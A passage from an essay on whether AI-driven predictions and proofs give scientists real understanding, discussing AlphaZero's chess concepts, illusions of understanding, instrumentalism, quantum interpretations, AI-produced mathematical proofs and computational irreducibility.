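|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero's line took two moves to reach the same square, with the bishop first making a threat from another square so that Black would push a pawn to chase it away. That pawn move exposed Black's king, and White could later give up the queen for a lasting advantage.

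The experiment was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from realising that the answers were often counterintuitive. But when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, it learned more from the concept examples than from random positions.

It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. The researchers tried to describe some of the concepts but warned that their descriptions might be incomplete. Lipton would accept that someone can understand a thing without being able to put it into words, as with his orrery. But nobody else could put what the grandmasters learned into words either, so their new skill did not give anyone an explanation.

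AlphaZero was not an agent of understanding, because people found the concepts and chose the puzzles. General language models come closer. In tests by Wiemann and colleagues, the strongest ones could explain the physics of about half the simulated worlds. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain other systems' discoveries, answer questions and set exercises to check what people have learned. The exercises would matter because a fluent explanation can convince people that they understand something they do not.

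### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett discuss this danger in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). Scientists who have an accurate model of a subject may think they understand the subject more deeply than they do. They may also believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those AI tools can test. They may treat the results as neutral, although a model reflects its data and the choices of the people who built it.

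Messeri and Crockett relied partly on earlier psychology research. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices worked. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb found that people thought they understood an invented natural phenomenon better if they had been told that scientists could already explain it. Someone who knows that a network can predict a protein's shape might likewise overestimate their own understanding.

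Explanations of AI models can also make people think they understand more than they do. In a 2021 study by Michael Chromik and colleagues, people without technical training studied explanations of a model's individual predictions. They became less confident that they understood the model after they were tested on it. The participants were not scientists working in their own field, so the study does not show how often scientists overestimate their understanding. *AI and the PI*, an essay about running a research group, describes how AI can quickly produce a polished plot or program with little explanation of why the analysis answers the question. The essay presents this as a viewpoint that still needs empirical testing.

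### Predicting without the network

A practical way to guard against such illusions is to ask people to predict new cases without the network. Some cases should differ from the ones they studied, because a person who has only memorised patterns, like the harbour master, can do well on familiar ones.

The knot theorem passes this test. Mathematicians can cut out a tube around a knot and glue it back in differently, and a fraction describes each way of doing so. The resulting space is hyperbolic for all but a few fractions. Davies and colleagues show that these exceptions should lie near −2 times the knot's signature. One well-known knot has a signature of −8, so its exceptions should be near 16, and all six lie between 16 and 20. The network had only predicted signatures, but the theorem let mathematicians answer a question about where these exceptions lie.

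Path identity passes too, since physicists can use it to design new experiments. The grandmasters and the ophthalmologists who learned to tell men's retinas from women's passed in part, though both groups faced new examples of a familiar task. The gravitational-wave detectors fail, because physicists still have to calculate how each design will perform. Newton's law would pass easily, but physicists understood it long before Lemos and colleagues trained their network.

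Biologists could run a similar test with the features of a protein model. They would study the features and then predict, without using the model, which changes to a protein's sequence will stop the protein from working. Other researchers would then make the altered proteins and test them. If the biologists did no better than colleagues who had never seen the features, they would have learned how to describe the model without learning much about proteins.

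## Whether prediction is enough, and who must understand

A biologist might study a protein model because she wants to understand proteins well enough to predict, without the model, which mutations will stop a protein from working. Defenders and critics of opaque models both assume that she should want this understanding, and disagree only about whether the models help her gain it. But the model already makes these predictions, so one can ask why she needs to make them herself.

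### Instrumentalism

Instrumentalism is the view that a theory need only predict observations correctly. In an unsigned preface to Copernicus's 1543 book on the planets, the theologian Andreas Osiander wrote that its hypotheses did not have to be true, or even probable, as long as the calculations matched observations. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a milder version in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that scientists can accept such a theory without believing its claims about things nobody can observe.

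The usual reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous, is that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. Neural networks weaken this reply a little. Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly, but the force laws they recovered from it were nonsense. Putnam's argument works better when a theory predicts a new kind of phenomenon, as Maxwell's did with electromagnetic waves, and the orbit network did not do this.

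Even an instrumentalist has reason to prefer Newton's theory to a harbour master's tide table, because the theory predicts more. A predictor that never failed would be a harder case. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly, for example by providing a vaccine or the structure of a protein, but never gives its reasons.

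The physicist David Deutsch discussed a similar oracle in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). It could predict how a spaceship would perform, but engineers would still have to design the ship and work out why a bad design failed. Deutsch added that the physical world is already an oracle of this kind, since it gives the result of any experiment we run. His argument is weaker now because a computer with a fast predictor can try millions of designs and keep the best, much as MELVIN did with quantum experiments. Engineers could end up with a working ship without understanding why the other designs would fail.

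### Who pays for understanding

The practical form of instrumentalism starts from why the public funds science. The National Endowment for the Arts gets about $200 million a year, while the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation together get more than $50 billion, or 250 times as much. Anthony Zador, the neuroscientist who wrote The Transmitter's essay on prediction without understanding, thinks taxpayers give science more because they want treatments and technology, and doubts that they do so because they find understanding beautiful. They would probably be content to get the treatments and technology without the understanding.

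But the budgets aren't conclusive evidence of what the public wants. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion, even though nobody expects it to cure a disease. Zador also thinks scientists should keep looking for principles, because a principle from one field can be useful in another. For example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and their work later inspired the networks computers use to recognise images.

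In *The Prediction Revolution* (2026), the neuroscientist and journalist Grace Huckins describes how prediction and understanding advanced together for centuries until AI separated them. Scientists have used AI to design drug candidates and to help paralysed people speak again, without always knowing why the predictions hold. Huckins asks whether we should still try to understand the universe if prediction alone can improve lives.

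Stanford University's *Is data advancing science at the cost of deeper insight?*, a 2025 interview, explains how Huckins came to the question while using machine learning to study brain scans. A model that predicted the best psychiatric drug for each patient would change lives. But other studies only predicted whether someone had depression, which a doctor can find out more cheaply by interviewing the patient. These studies also revealed little about how depression works. Huckins worries that scientists will make understanding a lower priority once they can produce practical benefits without it.

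They also think opaque predictions can help. A biologist who wants to know how changes in a protein's sequence affect its shape can get predicted shapes from AlphaFold instead of spending months in a laboratory. But AlphaFold 3 did badly in the tests with altered binding pockets, so someone who tested ideas on altered proteins this way might learn more about the program than about proteins.

Huckins overstated the case in an earlier essay by writing that it had never before made sense to ask whether science is about technology or understanding. Newcomen's steam engine worked for a century before Carnot's theory, and doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a full explanation of how they work. AI may be the first kind of tool that can separate the two aims in so many fields at once.

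Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from the book that includes a reply from Mario Krenn, the physicist behind MELVIN. Krenn expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He considers this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, and calls it the "dystopia of future science". He hopes other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Huckins is cautious about whether researchers could teach people what a network has learned in other fields, as they did with AlphaZero and the chess grandmasters. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would not be satisfied with a method they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues.

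Krenn's reply describes what physicists want, but a taxpayer who wants a cure could accept all of it and still refuse to pay for understanding. Heidari and Mohseni offer reasons she might share, even assuming for the sake of argument that AI is better than people at every core task of science. They argue that understanding is valuable in itself and that it lets people notice and correct failures, including those of the AI systems they rely on. It also lets a society dispute the claims on which it bases its decisions.

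The argument about failures is the most likely to persuade her, but a clinical trial can show that a drug doesn't work even if no one understands the drug. Understanding matters more where a trial is impossible or would come too late, as with a combination of diseases that no trial has covered. Heidari and Mohseni accept that doctors can use a treatment before anyone can explain it, as they still do with lithium. They ask researchers to label such treatments as not yet understood and to keep looking for the explanation. They admit that money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent finding the next one.

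### Does anyone understand quantum mechanics?

An instrumentalist might cite quantum mechanics as a theory that works although nobody understands it. Its modern form predicts the strength of an electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion. Yet Richard Feynman, who shared a Nobel Prize for developing that form, said in a 1964 lecture that nobody understands quantum mechanics.

The difficulty appears even with a single electron whose spin physicists can measure as "up" or "down". The theory might describe the electron by the numbers 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down. The probability of each result is the square of its number, so physicists will measure up 36% of the time and down 64% of the time. They agree about these percentages but not about what 0.6 and 0.8 describe. On the Copenhagen interpretation, which goes back to Bohr and Heisenberg, it makes no sense to ask whether the electron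 was up or down before the measurement. On the many-worlds interpretation, both results happen, in different branches of the universe. On the pilot-wave interpretation, the electron always has a definite position and a wave guides it.

In 2025 *Nature* surveyed researchers who work on quantum physics, and more than 1,100 replied. About 36% preferred the Copenhagen interpretation, 17% views on which the theory describes information rather than reality, 15% many worlds and 7% pilot waves. Only 24% thought their preferred interpretation was correct. Most of the others considered it merely adequate, or useful in some circumstances. Respondents were evenly split, 45% to 45%, on whether there is a boundary between quantum and classical objects.

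On de Regt's account, trained physicists understand quantum mechanics anyway, because they can recognise many of its consequences without exact calculation. For example, an electron in a box of width L has an energy proportional to 1/L², so squeezing it into a smaller space gives it more energy. A physicist can therefore tell at once that the smaller of two tiny crystals of the same material will glow bluer. De Regt and Dieks extended an idea of Heisenberg's, according to Krenn and colleagues, so it is not surprising that quantum mechanics meets their standard. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, de Regt's kind of understanding does not require the theory to be true.

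Strevens's standard for understanding is harder to meet because it requires a correct explanation. Physicists can explain hydrogen's spectral lines with the parts of quantum theory that all its interpretations share. But they don't agree on why a particular electron was measured as spin up, or even on whether there is anything to explain.

Quantum mechanics gave physicists a theory that they can write down in a few lines, teach to students and apply to new problems, but they still don't agree on what it describes. People who compare AI with early quantum physics usually treat this theory as the insight that eventually followed from decades of puzzling measurements. So even if AI follows the same course, researchers should expect a usable theory rather than an end to the puzzles.

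The physicists in *Nature*'s survey disagreed about what quantum mechanics means, but the theory itself is explicit, and a student can follow every step from its equations to hydrogen's spectrum. Biologists have not extracted any such theory from AlphaFold, so the physicists' disagreement does not support settling for opaque networks.

### Could a machine be the one that understands?

An AI system might itself understand a finding that no person understands. In 2009 the journal *Science* published reports on a robot that tested hypotheses about yeast genes and a program that found laws of motion in recordings of pendulums. The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams replied in a letter that machines might contribute to what Kuhn called normal science, but that they saw no way for machines to cause a revolution and establish a new physical law. They objected that the pendulum program's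 designers already knew the relevant law and variables.

Their objection was fair to the programs of 2009, but it is harder to apply to models that can propose a hypothesis and design an experiment to test it, as GPT-6 Astra did when it made two red balls collide. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test for which the physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected problems based on theoretical physicists' unpublished results. Each problem would take a leading expert about a day. In September 2026 the best models could solve about 60% of the problems ready by then, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90% of the full set. These problems belong to normal science, so the results do not refute Anderson and Abrahams, but machines now have much less to learn before they could attempt a scientific revolution.

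Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose to measure understanding by what someone or something can do. De Regt is one of the co-authors. Their benchmark covers people, AI models and people who use AI models, and assesses how far each of them

- has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon,
- can produce explanations that are consistent and fit the observations, and
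- can correctly infer what would happen if things were different.

A test on the tides might ask when the next high water is due, why most coasts have two a day, and how strong the tidal force would be if the moon were half as far away. The harbour master could answer only the first question. A language model could answer all three, but perhaps only because it was trained on textbooks. Tests in worlds with altered physics avoid that problem. In the rooms that Yang, Wang and colleagues designed, GPT-6 Astra occasionally identified the altered law and supported it with experiments, so by this standard it has some understanding.

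In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart argues that performance is not enough for understanding, and distinguishes abilities from skills. Most people can see an X-ray image, but a radiologist has learned to find tumours in it through deliberate practice and deserves credit for that. On Stuart's account, someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it successfully for their purposes and are responsible for having gained those skills. Responsibility requires awareness of what one is doing and control over it. Stuart holds that current algorithms have neither, so they have abilities but no skills. Since grasping an explanation also takes skill, Stuart concludes that these algorithms cannot have explanatory understanding either.

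Stuart relies here on the majority view among philosophers that AI systems are not responsible for anything, and admits that the issue is contentious. That view fits AlphaFold well, since AlphaFold has no concept of a protein, but it fits less well with a general model that can discuss proteins and plan experiments on them.

Stuart's requirement that one must deserve credit for understanding is also questionable. Suppose a woman wakes up after an accident able to read X-rays as well as any radiologist, and can explain each diagnosis and say what would change it. She deserves no praise for this, but it would be odd to deny that she understands the images. Similarly, AI systems may be able to understand even if they deserve no praise for it.

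According to Stuart, people can still gain understanding by learning to use AI as a tool. Stuart says that any laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding. This seems too generous, since the laboratory's researchers cannot use AlphaFold 2 to find out what heat or acid would do to a protein. They have become skilled at predicting shapes, which is only part of the subject.

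Heidari and Mohseni think that whether machines can understand would not settle what science needs. Even if an AI system fully understood a disease, people would still be unable to explain or dispute its claims. They want the understanding to be spread among people who can answer questions about it and train successors. They do not require everyone to understand everything, since scientists already rely on specialists in other fields.

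### The proofs of 2026

Most of the well-known scientific results of AI used to be predictions. In late 2026, AI systems also produced proofs of major results in mathematics and computer science. Every step of a proof is explicit, so it is not opaque in the way that a network's weights are, but people may still not understand it.

Alpöge's work with Claude proved the original Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the version for Dirichlet L-functions. The proof Alpöge released on 20 November had 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take about eight years. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it too. Someone could read that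 version in about two weeks at the same pace, but might still not see why the hypothesis is true.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to find out whether all the conditions in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", can hold at once. With *n* statements there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of true and false, or about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 statements. Computer scientists knew faster methods than trying them all, but the hypothesis implied that the time any method needs on the hardest lists grows at least as fast as *c*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *c* is some fixed number greater than 1. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in October 2026 that their AI systems had refuted it. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

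One likely reason for the difference is that an algorithm is a procedure that people can run, take apart and shorten. Finding a simpler proof usually means working out which parts of the original matter, though the researchers may have had help from AI. The difference does not seem to come from how much people contributed at the start. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge guided the work until Claude moved ahead near the end. Anthropic's model, however, found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input.

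Heidari and Mohseni would call the Riemann proof *verified*, and *understood* only when mathematicians can explain, defend and contest it. They compare such results with the four-colour theorem, the result that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked more cases than anyone could read. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. An AI proof may have no strategy that anyone understands.

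The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also overturned an assumption behind many other results, so it is a little like the revolutions that Anderson and Abrahams thought machines could not cause. But computer scientists had always known it was an assumption, and they did not have to give up their general framework.

Proofs have a more limited role in empirical science, because they show only what follows from the assumptions. In 1899 Planck derived Wien's law from a formula for entropy that he believed was the only possible one. A proof checker could have confirmed the derivation, and might have exposed a gap in his argument that no other formula was possible. Physicists would still have needed the measurements of 1900 to find out which formula hot bodies obey.

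A proof can still show that a physical theory is mathematically well defined. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved this in four dimensions for pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A committee of outside experts accepted the result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). Physicists already had experimental reasons to believe that the theory describes part of nature, and the proof does not add to those.

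### Processes with no shortcut

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has long argued that some processes have no short explanation, however clever the person or machine looking for one. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he calls such processes computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to follow them step by step.

His examples are rows of black and white cells. The top row has one black cell, and a fixed rule sets the colour of each cell in the rows below according to the cells above it. One rule makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours in the row above was black. This rule has a shortcut, because a mathematician can prove without drawing any rows that after 1,024 steps only two cells will be black, 1,024 places to either side of the starting cell.

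Another rule, which Wolfram calls rule 30, is almost as short. If a cell and its right neighbour were both white, the cell takes the old colour of its left neighbour, and otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. The middle column then begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no obvious pattern. When Wolfram offered prizes in 2019 for answers to three questions about this column, nobody knew how to find the millionth colour without doing most of the work of computing the earlier rows. If there is no way to do so, someone can know the rule perfectly and still be unable to explain briefly why the millionth cell is black.

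Wolfram applied the argument to AI in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024). A neural network cannot skip the steps of an irreducible process any more than a person can. He expects science, with or without AI, to succeed where shortcuts exist.

A process is not irreducible just because it is complicated. AlphaFold predicts the final shape of many proteins without following their atoms, so some shortcut from sequence to shape exists, even if it is too long to keep in mind. There may be no shortcut for predicting the route a protein takes to that shape. Claims that no shortcut exists are hard to prove, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which also set a limit on shortcuts, turned out to be false.
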